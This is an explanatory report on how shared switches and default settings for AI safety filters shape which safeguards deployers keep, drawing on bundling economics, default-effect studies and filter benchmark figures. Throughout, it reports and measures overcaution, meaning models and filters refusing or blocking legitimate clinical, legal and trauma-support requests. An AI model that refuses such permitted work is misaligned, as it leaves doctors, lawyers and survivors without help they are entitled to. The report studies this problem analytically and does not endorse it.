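# How Bundling and Defaults in AI Safety Tools Affect What Deployers Keep Switched On

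## What are deployers, safeguard packages and defaults?

Many companies that sell an AI product did not make the model inside it. They rent the model from a company such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and it comes with safeguards: filters that block hateful or sexual text, refusals trained into the model, and prompts for a person to approve an action before the software carries it out. The renting company can loosen or switch off some of these safeguards. How many it keeps may depend on decisions the safeguards' maker made long before, especially whether several safeguards share one switch and which setting applies if nobody changes it.

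Suppose a gynaecologist asks a chatbot for doctors about pain during intercourse after childbirth, and a filter on sexual content blocks the answer. The developer can relax that filter and leave the ones on hate speech and harassment alone if each has its own switch. But if all the filters share one switch, the developer must either accept the blocked answers or turn off every filter, including those that caused no trouble. The worry is that many would turn them all off.

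Clinical products do run into blocks of this kind. Spencer, in *Why is my sensitive content getting blocked*, a help page of the clinical chatbot BastionGPT, warns customers that a report involving sexual misconduct or child protection may come back cut short, or not at all. Spencer puts this down to the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic underneath, whose guardrails no downstream product can fully remove. (A vendor has an obvious interest in blaming its suppliers, but developers elsewhere make the same complaint.)

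### Providers and deployers

A provider is the company that makes the AI model or the safety tool. A deployer is the organisation or developer that runs a product on a provider's model and chooses its settings.

European law defines deployers slightly differently. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A hospital that subscribes to the medical chatbot fits that definition, but the firm that built the chatbot may well count as a provider, because the Act distinguishes between a model and a system. The European Commission explains that a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide to the Act, a company that puts a chatbot on the market under its own brand is therefore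 the provider of that system, even though another company made the model. Because this report is about who switches safeguards off, it distinguishes between those who make a safeguard and those who set it, and so treats the chatbot firm as a deployer even if the Act calls it a provider.

The law also treats the deployer as a single body. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a company is the deployer, and employees who act under its instructions are not separate deployers. In practice, one engineer may change a filter setting without asking anybody. Experiments on defaults mostly observe individuals, so their findings probably apply better to that engineer than to a company with a compliance department.

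The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use, according to the July 2026 wording reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Such a deployer would have to keep a filter on if the instructions required it, but not merely because the filter was on by default. A deployer also becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

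### One request on its way through the layers

Suppose the gynaecologist submits the question. If the chatbot firm has its own checks, they run first. The firm might strip out patients' names or run a moderation model it chose, and it has complete control over these checks.

The question then reaches the provider's servers, where filters check it before it goes to the model. Some filters are locked, so the deployer cannot switch them off. Others are adjustable, which means that the provider builds the filter and fixes a range of settings, and the deployer picks one. Locked filters can block legitimate questions. The makers of Celse AI, a research tool for Turkish lawyers, describe a case in *False-positive PROHIBITED_CONTENT block on legitimate legal-professional content*. A lawyer preparing a fraud defence asked about a client's personal relationship, one of Google's locked filters blocked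 the query, and the firm had no setting to change.

If the question passes, the model may still refuse to answer it. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and a deployer can influence these refusals only indirectly, for instance through standing instructions sent with every message. If the model does answer, the answer goes through another round of locked and adjustable filters, and then possibly the firm's own checks, before the doctor sees it.

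The filters and the trained refusals work separately. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, and the model gets no feedback when a filter blocks its answer. A deployer who switches off every adjustable filter therefore still has a model that refuses some requests. The makers of an app that helps rape survivors write reports for the police found this out after an update to Gemini, Google's family of models. In the forum post *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, they complain that the model would no longer engage "even with every filter disabled". Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported the same complaint from Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, and treated it as a fault in the filter settings. Google had not given a cause at that point,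 so a fault is possible. But the forum post also mentions replies such as "I can't help with that", which seem to come from the model itself.

It is hard to tell from the outside which layer has blocked a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the provider's input filter, the model's written refusal and the output filter, and finds that benchmarks usually report all three as one refusal rate. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the input filter stopped 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of what looked like over-caution by the model. The split will differ for other models and prompts. A deployer who guesses the wrong layer can switch off a safeguard without reducing refusals.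 In *Issue with Gemini Safety Settings in Medical Applications*, a developer uploading videos of simulated medical procedures had turned off the filter in each setting and still received empty replies.

An agent is a system in which the model takes actions, such as running a command or changing a patient's record, as well as writing text. Agents add another safeguard, the permission prompt, which halts the agent until a person approves the action. The agent's maker designs the prompt, and the deployer or user usually decides which actions still need one.

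### Packages and defaults

In an all-or-nothing package, one switch controls several safeguards, so a deployer who drops one drops them all. If the safeguards are separable, the deployer can loosen or switch off each one alone. A provider can also lock a core of safeguards and leave the rest adjustable. For the Gemini models, Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists fixed protections against severe harms alongside separate filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content. With separable filters, the developer of the medical chatbot can adjust just the filter that causes the trouble. With a locked core, the developer can do so only if that filter is outside the core.

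A provider can also grant a scoped exception, which loosens a safeguard for one named case and leaves it on elsewhere. Müller (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, asked Microsoft for something like this. Müller's company transcribes notes for psychologists and psychiatrists, and the self-harm filter kept blocking phrases such as "no self-injury intentions", which clinicians have to record. A Microsoft moderator replied that Azure does not support fully removing the self-harm protections on general-purpose endpoints, but does support carefully scoped exceptions for controlled clinical settings with documented safeguards. Müller had already requested one and had seen no change, and wrote that without a solution the company would have to switch providers. This is also a package deal in a sense, because a deployer that leaves a provider over one filter loses all of that provider's safeguards, though it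 will normally find others at the next provider.

The default is the setting that applies if nobody changes it. A deployer has to act to turn off a safeguard that is on by default, or to turn on one that is off by default. A locked safeguard is the extreme case, a default that nobody can change. Providers do change their defaults. Under Google's *Safety settings* for Gemini, the adjustable filters are off by default, while for the older PaLM models six filters blocked content by default.

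This makes it harder to infer deployers' wishes from their settings. A deployer whose filter is off may have deliberately rejected it or may never have opened the settings page. If the filter was on by default, someone must have turned it off. An off setting is almost uninformative when the filter is off by default, so the useful evidence comes from deployers who turned it on.

### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

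For most filters, the default also sets how strict the filter is. The filter scores each message on how likely it is to contain a given kind of harm, or how severe that harm is, and blocks messages that score at or above a threshold. A false alarm is a harmless request or action that the safeguard blocks or flags, and a miss is a harmful one that it lets through.

An invented example with six messages to the medical chatbot shows the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Four are doctors' questions, which the sexual-content filter scores at 0.1, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.7. Two are requests for pornography, which it scores at 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both requests for pornography but also two of the doctors' questions, giving two false alarms and no misses. At 0.8, all the doctors' questions get through, but so does one request for pornography. No threshold gets all six right, because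 one of the doctors' questions scores higher than one of the requests for pornography. A better filter could separate them, but the deployer can usually change only the threshold.

Safety filters can flag plainly harmless questions. *RELIANCE* (Balloli, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested three moderation models on material about pregnancy, and one of them, OpenAI's omni-moderation, flagged "How much kicking should a pregnant woman feel?" as violence. It wrongly flagged 3.57% of users' questions, each of which came with a video transcript. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma flagged none of the questions but flagged 4.2% and 0.5% of the answers, respectively. The models follow different guidelines, so these figures can't be used to rank them. In a product where nearly every request is legitimate, even a 3.57% error rate would mean about 36 wrongly flagged questions in every thousand,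 and most of the questions the filter flagged would be harmless.

### The claim in three links

The claim that bundling makes deployers drop their safeguards is really a chain, and it can break at any link:

1. *Friction.* A control that is too strict for a product blocks enough harmless work to cost the deployer something.
2. *Change.* That cost leads the deployer to change the settings, instead of putting up with it or finding a way round.
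3. *Packaging.* Because the safeguards share a switch, the change removes all of them.

Whether a control is "too strict" depends on the product as much as on the control, so testing the friction link means counting false alarms in the deployer's own traffic rather than relying on general figures. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 3 of 610 conversations about mental health, or 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 refused 10, many of them questions about psychiatric medication or requests in a clinician's voice, and none of the other models in the test refused any. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight biomedical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On medical exam questions, the refusals clustered in basic science, such as physiology and how drugs act on receptors. A company whose product helps people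 talk about low mood might never notice a refusal from Fable 5, while one that helps medical students revise pharmacology could find the model close to useless.

To test the change link, one could compare deployers who met many false alarms with similar deployers who met few, and see who changed their settings. Better still, a provider could vary the filter threshold at random. Posts on developers' forums are weaker evidence. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a team that had loosened the filters as far as Microsoft allowed, so that they blocked only high-risk content, and then met a false alarm that persisted even after the team redacted the prompt. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer tried rewording questions, changing the chatbot's instructions and adjusting the filters, and then asked for a way to reduce the filtering "without disabling moderation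 entirely". These posts show that friction sometimes leads to looser settings, and that people try other remedies along the way. They don't show how often this happens, because developers who put up with the friction had no reason to post.

Testing whether packaging affects which filters deployers keep on requires a comparison in which strictness stays the same and only the switches differ. Researchers could give two groups of deployers the same over-strict filter, with one group using a single switch for all filters and the other using a separate switch for each, then count how many of the unrelated filters are still on after a few weeks. Deployers with separate switches may still turn down several filters together. Müller, whose trouble came from the self-harm filter, had also turned the other filters down as far as Microsoft allowed.

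The count has to include deployers who keep the whole package on, because a shared switch can also deter people from turning off a filter they would otherwise have dropped. Suppose 100 deployers each run four filters, one of them too strict. With separate switches, 60 deployers turn off only the strict one, which loses 60 filters out of 400. With a shared switch, some of those 60 will keep all four filters rather than lose them all. If 20 deployers drop the package, 80 filters are lost, and bundling has done harm. If only 10 drop it, 40 filters are lost, and bundling has kept more in place than separate switches would have. In general, a shared switch for *n* safeguards loses more of them than separate switches only if the share of deployers who drop the package is greater than 1/*n* of the share who would have turned off the strict one alone. Counting every filter equally somewhat overstates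 the benefit of bundling, since the filter that causes a product the most trouble is often the one it needs least. A medical chatbot, for example, can probably do without a strict filter on sexual content more easily than without the other three.

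## Why would one strict control lead someone to switch off a whole package?

A safeguard has both benefits and drawbacks for a deployer. A hate-speech filter may spare a company a scandal or a lawsuit, but it also takes computing time and turns away some customers with legitimate questions. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of one add-on filter, describes the same tradeoff, in which a filter can reduce exposure to harmful requests but adds false refusals and computation. Some safeguards have only drawbacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined a stack of defences in which one member blocked nothing harmful and raised false refusals on harmless prompts from 8% to 39%.

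A safeguard's private value is its benefits minus its drawbacks, as the deployer sees them. Deployers can judge each safeguard by its own value when each has a separate switch, but they have to go by the total when one switch controls them all.

### A keep-or-drop model

Suppose the firm behind the medical chatbot has five safeguards with private values of +3, +2, +2, +1 and −10, where each point stands for $1,000 over the coming year. The −10 belongs to the sexual-content filter, which blocks so many gynaecologists' questions that customers leave. The total is −2, so the firm does better with no safeguards than with all five. If switching off the package takes no effort, the firm will do it and lose four safeguards it wanted. With separate switches, it would turn off only the strict filter.

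In practice, somebody has to find the setting to switch the package off, test the product again and perhaps persuade a manager. If this work counts as a loss of 3 points and keeping the package on as a loss of 2, the firm leaves it on.

Now suppose the strict filter is less of a nuisance and scores −5. The total is +3, so the firm keeps the package even if switching it off takes no effort. With separate switches, the firm would have dropped the strict filter, so the shared switch leaves more protection in place in this case.

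| Value of the strict filter | Effort of switching off | Total value of the package | Safeguards left with one switch | Safeguards left with separate switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| −10 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 4 |
| −5 | 0 | +3 | 5 | 4 |

If the safeguards have private values *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and switching off takes effort *s*, the deployer keeps the whole package as long as *v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ is greater than −*s*. If each safeguard has its own switch, the deployer keeps safeguard *i* as long as *v*ᵢ is greater than −*s*.

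Bundling does damage when the strictest filter burdens many deployers by more than all the other safeguards are worth to them. With five safeguards, a shared switch loses more of them than separate switches if over a fifth of the firms that would drop only the strict filter drop the whole package instead. Suppose the other four are worth 8 to every firm, switching is free, and the burden of the strict filter varies evenly across firms from 0 to 10. The burden exceeds 8 for exactly a fifth of the firms, which drop the package, so both designs lose the same number of safeguards. If the burden instead ranges up to 20, three fifths of the firms drop the package, and the shared switch loses three times as many safeguards as separate switches would.

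The effort of switching also gives the default its force. If the package starts switched off, the firm turns it on only if the total is greater than *s*. With an effort of 3, any total between −3 and +3 therefore leaves the default in place, whichever way the provider set it. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends using this effort deliberately, by making security the default and insecure behaviour the option that takes more time or trouble. (Effort is probably only part of the reason defaults stick.)

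The effort of changing a setting can also keep a package off after the provider has fixed the problem. Suppose the strict filter is worth −12 to a firm, which brings the package's total to −4. Switching everything off takes effort equivalent to 3, so the firm does it. The provider then improves the filter to −6, which raises the total to +2. A firm that never touched the setting keeps the package on, but the firm that switched it off leaves it off, because switching it back on would take 3 in effort for a gain of 2.

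Some products, such as the Linux security system SELinux, have a master switch as well as separate ones. With the original values, a firm gains 10 points by finding and dropping the strict filter but only 2 by using the master switch, because it also loses the other four safeguards, which are worth 8. The master switch therefore makes sense only if finding the strict filter takes at least 8 points of extra effort. But a firm that values the other four at only 1 point altogether will use the master switch if finding the strict filter takes more than 1 point of effort. Some searching is likely, since a deployer often can't tell which layer blocked a request.

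### What the economics of bundling adds

Economists have studied a similar problem from the seller's side. The standard framework comes from Adams and Yellen's *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (1976), which distinguishes pure bundling, where customers can buy the goods only together, from mixed bundling, where they can also buy them separately. An all-or-nothing package is a pure bundle, while a settings page with a master switch and separate switches is closer to a mixed one.

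Sellers bundle because customers have different tastes. Suppose one cinema would pay $8 for a western and $3 for a comedy, and another would pay the reverse. If a distributor prices the films separately, the most it can earn is $16, by charging $8 for each and selling one to each cinema. If it sells the pair for $11, both cinemas buy and it earns $22. Schmalensee (1981), in *Commodity Bundling*, analyzed the case where customers' valuations follow a normal distribution. Pure bundling works by reducing the differences in what customers will pay, and it earns more than separate sales if the average valuation is high enough.

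The same averaging happens with safeguards. Suppose the private value of each of four filters varies between deployers around an average of +1, with a standard deviation of 2, and a deployer's value for one filter is unrelated to its value for the others. If each filter has its own switch and switching takes no effort, about 69% of deployers keep any given filter. The package has an average value of +4 but a standard deviation of only 4, because high and low values partly cancel out, so about 84% keep it. If the average value of each filter is −1 instead, 31% keep a separate filter but only 16% keep the package. Bundling therefore tends to increase the share of deployers who keep the filters when their average value is positive, and reduce it when the average is negative. If the same deployers dislike all four filters, their values don't cancel out, and bundling makes no difference to the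 share who keep them.

The economics of bundling applies only partly to safety filters. A film distributor can cut the price of an unpopular bundle, while a provider usually gives its filters away and can make the package more attractive only by improving or loosening them. Kobayashi's *Not Ready for Prime Time?* (2005) surveyed the bundling literature and found that the vast majority of papers were theoretical, with restrictive assumptions about monopoly and competition. These papers show what could happen under those assumptions but provide little evidence of how often it does.

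Schmalensee also found that pure bundling apparently always leaves buyers worse off than separate sales. The keep-or-drop model gives a similar result. If switching is free, separate switches give the firm 8 points in every version of the example, while a single switch gives it 0 or 3. A deployer therefore has no reason to want the single switch, and any argument for it has to be based on someone else's interests.

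### Harms that fall on other people

Switching off safety controls often puts people outside the firm at risk. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,100 dangerous medical questions in ten categories. In some categories, such as deliberate overdose, the likely victim is the person typing. In others, such as covert poisoning and drugging someone for sexual assault, the victim may never have heard of the chatbot. The firm might suffer if the case reached a court or a newspaper, but it bears only a fraction of the harm. The rest, which economists call an externality, doesn't enter into its decision.

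Suppose the filter that leaves the firm 5 points worse off prevents 7 points of harm to outsiders. Its net benefit to everyone is 2 points, but a firm with separate switches turns it off, while bundling keeps it on. Effects on outsiders also make it worse when bundling fails. If the four other safeguards protect outsiders too, a firm that turns off the whole package because of a −10 filter removes that protection without considering it.

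A provider could get the benefit without this risk by locking only the filter that protects outsiders and giving the others separate switches. A deployer unhappy with the lock can still change providers. Regulators could also make a deployer pay for more of the harm through fines or liability, which would make the filter worth more to the deployer.

### Is it rational to refuse protection?

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) applied this kind of sum to ordinary computer users, who are known for ignoring advice about passwords and suspicious links. He argued that they are right to ignore it. If an attack does harm *H* to each victim, and some advice cuts a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*, the advice is worth following only if the yearly burden of doing so is less than Δ*p* × *H*. For rare attacks, this is a tiny amount. If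 an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up, advice that prevented it completely would have to take less than 0.98 seconds a day to be worth following.

Herley estimated that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, in which a fake website collects passwords. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss was 2.2 minutes per user per year. A user who followed the advice of the time and spent a minute a day inspecting web addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long. Users also bore little of the financial loss, because American banks generally refunded stolen funds and federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days.

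Herley also claimed that an ever-growing burden leads users to reject all advice, including good advice. This is close to the worry that one strict control will lead someone to switch off a whole package, but Herley did not measure whether it happens. Herley wrote that much of the advice was beneficial but took too much effort for what it delivered.

One weakness of the argument is that it assumes that if users ignore the advice, its burden must outweigh its benefit, which rules out the possibility that users are making a mistake. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested the claim with real but small stakes. They invited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5, told them the chance that a script would "hack" the account and empty it, and offered a second login step by text message that would cut the risk by a stated amount.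 The team timed the extra step and valued that time at each person's estimated wage to work out which choice was better for each person.

Roughly half the participants chose correctly. They responded to costs and risks, and chose better when the risk was high. At medium risk, 58% made the better choice in the first round and 69% in the second. At the lowest risk, where Herley's argument should apply most strongly, they did much worse. They also tended to repeat their first decision, and their earlier behaviour explained more of their choices than their knowledge of the costs did. This suggests that deployers who switch off a package during one bad week may leave it off for longer than the costs and risks justify.

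Herley's argument also needs some adjustment to apply to filters. Following security advice takes effort every day, even when nothing happens, whereas a content filter runs by itself and inconveniences the deployer only when it blocks something it shouldn't. Both still involve weighing a frequent, small inconvenience against a rare, large harm that falls mostly on somebody else.

### The compliance budget

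In the keep-or-drop model, a strict safeguard can cause others to be switched off only if they share a switch. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) describe how this could happen without a shared switch. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. Employees weighed the burdens and benefits to themselves and to the company, and the researchers concluded that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance wanes. They recommend that companies manage this willingness like a financial budget and use it where it matters most. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the same research, adds that the burden builds up across tasks, and that the burden employees perceive matters more than the burden an outsider could measure.

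An invented example shows why the effects of controls don't simply add up. Suppose an employee will put up with 8 minutes of security chores a day, but there are 10 minutes of them: four chores that take a minute each and a fifth that takes 6. If the employee can skip the long one, the four short ones fit easily. If the company enforces the long one, only 2 minutes are left, so the employee drops two of the short ones, even though each was worth doing. Similarly, a safeguard that deployers can't switch off could lead them to switch off others, even if each safeguard had its own switch.

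The evidence for a budget is thin. Seventeen interviews can show that people talk about security in terms of cost, but not that each person has a limit, or where it lies. Unless somebody measures the limit beforehand, any lapse can be explained afterwards by saying the budget ran out. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of 126 employees' reasons for breaking security rules, again found a perceived conflict between security and productive work. That supports the idea that friction matters, but people could resent each rule separately without having one budget for all of them. Fallon, Morales and Casey have since built the budget into a game-theoretic model of well-meaning employees who break the rules, but they assume the budget exists and don't test it. Another objection is that busy people rarely do sums. They use rules of thumb and settle for what seems good enough, according to *By revisiting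 security training through economics principles*, a 2020 post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze.

These studies also concern employees who have to do something themselves, so they probably apply better to a programmer who must approve an agent's every action than to a company whose filter runs unattended on a server. For the company, the budget would have to be the time its engineers are willing to spend on complaints.

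### Why false alarms dominate when harm is rare

Even a good filter can produce many of those complaints. Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It correctly blocks 900 requests and wrongly blocks 9,990, so only about 8% of its blocks are correct.

Catching more harmful requests hardly raises the share of blocks that are right. A filter that caught all 1,000 would still be right only 9% of the time, whereas halving the false alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the share to 15%. The share is *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*), where *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *T* is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *F* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. When *p* is very small, *F* has to be very small too, or most blocks will be wrong.

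Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site that logs a million events a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten events. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that missed nothing could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 events. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". This was a guess about how people would react, though a plausible one. Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people use automation and found that false alarms commonly cause people to neglect it. Often, whoever set the threshold had not considered how rare the danger was.

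Current AI filters have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested several filters on their set of dangerous questions and on 1,000 harmless ones from American medical licensing exams. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters on a different set of prompts, and PolyGuard-8B had one of the better balances between misses and false alarms. The table applies the measured rates to the imaginary million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful.

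| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are right | False alarms per correct block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 1% | 8% | 11 |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 75 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 0.2% | 19% | 4 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 90.4% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 101 |

Llama Guard catches more than twice as many dangerous questions as OpenAI's filter, but a deployer would probably find it much harder to tolerate. Real traffic will differ from exam questions and benchmarks. At the false-alarm rate of OpenAI's filter on users' questions in the *RELIANCE* test, only about 1% of the questions it blocked would be dangerous.

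A filter can be worth having even if most of its blocks are false alarms. The last column shows the number of false alarms for each correct block. Llama Guard is worth using if the benefit of stopping one harmful request outweighs the harm of blocking 75 questions from doctors. For society as a whole, it clearly does if the request would have led to a poisoning. But the firm hears from the 75 doctors and probably never learns that a poisoning was prevented, so it may notice little besides the false alarms.

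A deployer can't ignore a filter that blocks, as an operator can ignore an alarm that only warns, so a deployer who has lost patience with the filter must loosen it or switch it off. In *Effect of false alarm rate on pilot use and trust of automation*, Cafarelli studied that choice in 1998 among American F-16 pilots in a flight simulator. Their missile-warning sensor had two levels of automation and could also be turned off. As false alarms became more frequent, the pilots trusted the sensor less and moved to the lower level, but even those with little trust in it preferred some automation to none. Cafarelli attributed this partly to the danger of the task. The simulated missiles were aimed at the pilots themselves, so the sensor benefited only them. A deployer whose filter protects strangers has less reason to keep it on at a looser setting instead of switching it off.

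### What would count against the model

To test the keep-or-drop model, researchers would need to measure private values before deployers change any settings, for instance by counting false alarms and asking what each filter is worth to the business. If they instead infer the values from what deployers later switched off, the model will fit any behaviour.

If deployers weigh the benefits of the whole package against its trouble, then among those whose filter is equally troublesome, the ones who get more out of the rest of the package should switch the package off less often. If they switch it off just as often, they are not weighing the two, and a rule of thumb such as "turn it off if it causes trouble" would describe them better.

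If each filter has its own switch, deployers should leave on the filters that caused no trouble. If they turn those off as well, the shared switch was not the reason. They may have run out of patience, as the compliance budget suggests, or never found the other filters useful. The model also predicts that a shared switch will keep on some mildly annoying filters that deployers would otherwise turn off. If researchers never found such filters, the argument that bundling protects filters would fail.

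Making the package harder to switch off should have the most effect on deployers who are only slightly dissatisfied with it. A confirmation page might deter a firm that loses 2 points by keeping the package, but it is unlikely to deter one that loses 50. If small obstacles deterred both firms equally, their reluctance would have to come from something other than effort, such as a belief that the provider's setting is recommended.

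## How strict can a default be before people change it?

The effort of changing a setting is only one reason people leave it alone. They may also read the default as advice, assuming whoever chose it knew what most people need. They may treat it as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss. Some people never notice that the setting exists.

How strict a default can be before people change it depends on why they keep it. The effort of changing it deters them only up to a point, as in the keep-or-drop model. Those who treat it as advice will keep it only while they trust the adviser, and a very strict setting can itself make them suspicious. People who have never noticed the setting may put up with almost any strictness until something goes wrong.

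### The average effect, and a dispute about it

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons between people who had to opt in and people who had to opt out, with 73,675 participants. On average, the default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points in yes-or-no choices. For example, if 40% of people would tick a box to join a scheme, roughly 67% would stay in it if they had to tick a box to leave.

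The effect varied widely. In 46 of the comparisons, people clearly moved towards the default. In ten there was no significant effect, and in two people moved away from it. Defaults had stronger effects in consumer choices than in environmental ones, and when people were likely to see them as a recommendation or as the status quo. Ease of switching made no detectable difference, but hardly any of the studies varied it systematically. Real policies sometimes change how easy it is to switch. Chile, for example, replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

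Journals prefer positive results, which can inflate an average like this one. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for such a bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) later reanalysed a large collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04 standard deviations. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when the team used only the most precise estimate from each study. Both corrected figures for this group have ranges from zero to almost half a standard deviation. The paper's title therefore overstates its results for this group, which leave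 open whether these nudges have an effect.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. A bell curve centred near zero implies that about half of all nudges backfire. Since 91% of the observed estimates are positive, the correction can only be right if researchers left a great many failures unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did little, a few did a lot and hardly any backfired. A method that doesn't assume a bell curve and uses only the positive results gives them an average of 0.37 (range 0.14 to 0.60). *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimated the effect of defaults separately, from 14 observations, at 0.58 (range 0.17 to 1.00).

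Defaults probably work, and sometimes strongly. But their effects vary so much that a provider can't use an average to predict what will happen if it makes one filter stricter. That requires experiments that changed how demanding the default was.

### Turning down the heating

Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, ran a randomised experiment in an OECD office building. During a winter heating season, they changed the default temperatures on the office thermostats and recorded the temperatures employees chose over six weeks. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen temperature by 0.38°C on average. The researchers could attribute 65% of this drop, or about 0.25°C, to occupants' behaviour. People who had adjusted their thermostats more before the experiment responded less to the new default.

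Cutting the default thermostat setting by 1°C lowered the settings people chose more than cutting it by 2°C. This can happen if the larger cut leads enough people to override the default. Suppose everyone in an office would choose 21°C, and anyone who rejects the default returns to that. If the default drops by 1°C and 60% of people keep it, the average setting falls by 0.6°C. If it drops by 2°C and only 25% keep it, the average falls by 0.5°C. The average change here equals the size of the cut times the share of people who accept it, so doubling the cut lowers the average by less whenever it more than halves that share. The same calculation applies to a filter threshold if deployers who reject the default return to the setting they would have chosen anyway.

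At the University of Delaware, *Nudgeable, to a degree* (2025) tested temperature defaults in 566 rooms in student residences. The experiment varied the default temperature and how often the thermostat returned to it, and every version had some effect. A survey afterwards pointed to three main reasons for keeping the default: the effort of repeatedly changing the temperature, concern for other people's comfort, and not knowing how the thermostat worked. Some students kept the default because they believed they couldn't change it. On average, students felt neutral or slightly positive about the experiment, but those who thought they had no choice may not have thought to object. Resetting the default every week saved about 9% more energy in winter, on top of the 28% saved by more efficient heating settings.

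In *Nudges for People Who Think*, Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto found no systematic relation between the default and the setting people chose. Participants set an imaginary thermostat whose default lay anywhere from 14°C to 32°C. They said they had thought about comfort and cost, and many suspected a trick, especially when the default was extreme. In a second experiment, the researchers gave a reason for the default, such as protecting the environment. Choices moved only slightly, and the suspicion remained.

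Most of what had kept students at the default in Delaware was absent from the imaginary thermostat study. Participants could not overlook the question, and every answer took the same effort. The main remaining reason to follow the default was to treat it as advice, and few people would take advice to heat a room to 32°C. The answers also had no consequences, and the conference abstract doesn't give the number of participants, so the study may have missed a small effect. Still, the contrast suggests that people keep a strict default mainly because they overlook it or because changing it takes effort, and a developer who has just received a complaint about a blocked answer is unlikely to overlook it.

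### Do high savings defaults make people leave the plan?

Retirement plans are more relevant to total opt-out than office heating is. An employee who finds the office too cold can just turn up the heating, but one who dislikes a plan's default contribution can either lower it or stay out of the plan altogether. Many American employers kept their default contributions low because they feared that a high one would discourage people from joining.

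Beshears, Benartzi, Mason and Milkman tested this fear in *How Do Consumers Respond When Default Options Push the Envelope?* (2017). Their subjects were 10,000 employees who visited a website to enrol in their employer's plan between November 2016 and July 2017. The site showed each employee a default contribution rate, chosen at random from 6% to 11% of pay in one-point steps. The comparison group saw 6%, a typical default. The researchers then checked each person's contribution rate 60 days after the visit.

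Employees who saw a default contribution rate of 6% contributed an average of 6.11% of pay, and higher defaults raised that average by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. According to Voya Financial's *Voya Research Shows Opportunity to Push Default Savings Rates Much Higher* (2017), a press release from the company that ran the website, defaults of 7% to 10% did not reduce enrolment. At 11%, the share of employees who stayed out of the plan rose by 3.7 percentage points.

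So even a default almost twice as high as the usual one led few people to leave the plan. But an employee who disliked 11% could choose 5%, much as a deployer can lower the threshold on an adjustable filter. The experiment therefore measured how many people leave entirely when they also have a milder option. An all-or-nothing package has no such option, and the experiment doesn't show how many of the people who chose a lower rate would otherwise have left.

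The 11% default was also only a suggestion to employees who were already choosing to enrol. Voya Financial predicted that the results would carry over to automatic enrolment, where employees are in the plan unless they leave. The default has much more power there. Choukhmane (2019) reports in a set of slides, *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, that roughly 50% of employees participate after one year when they have to sign up, and over 90% when the employer enrols them automatically.

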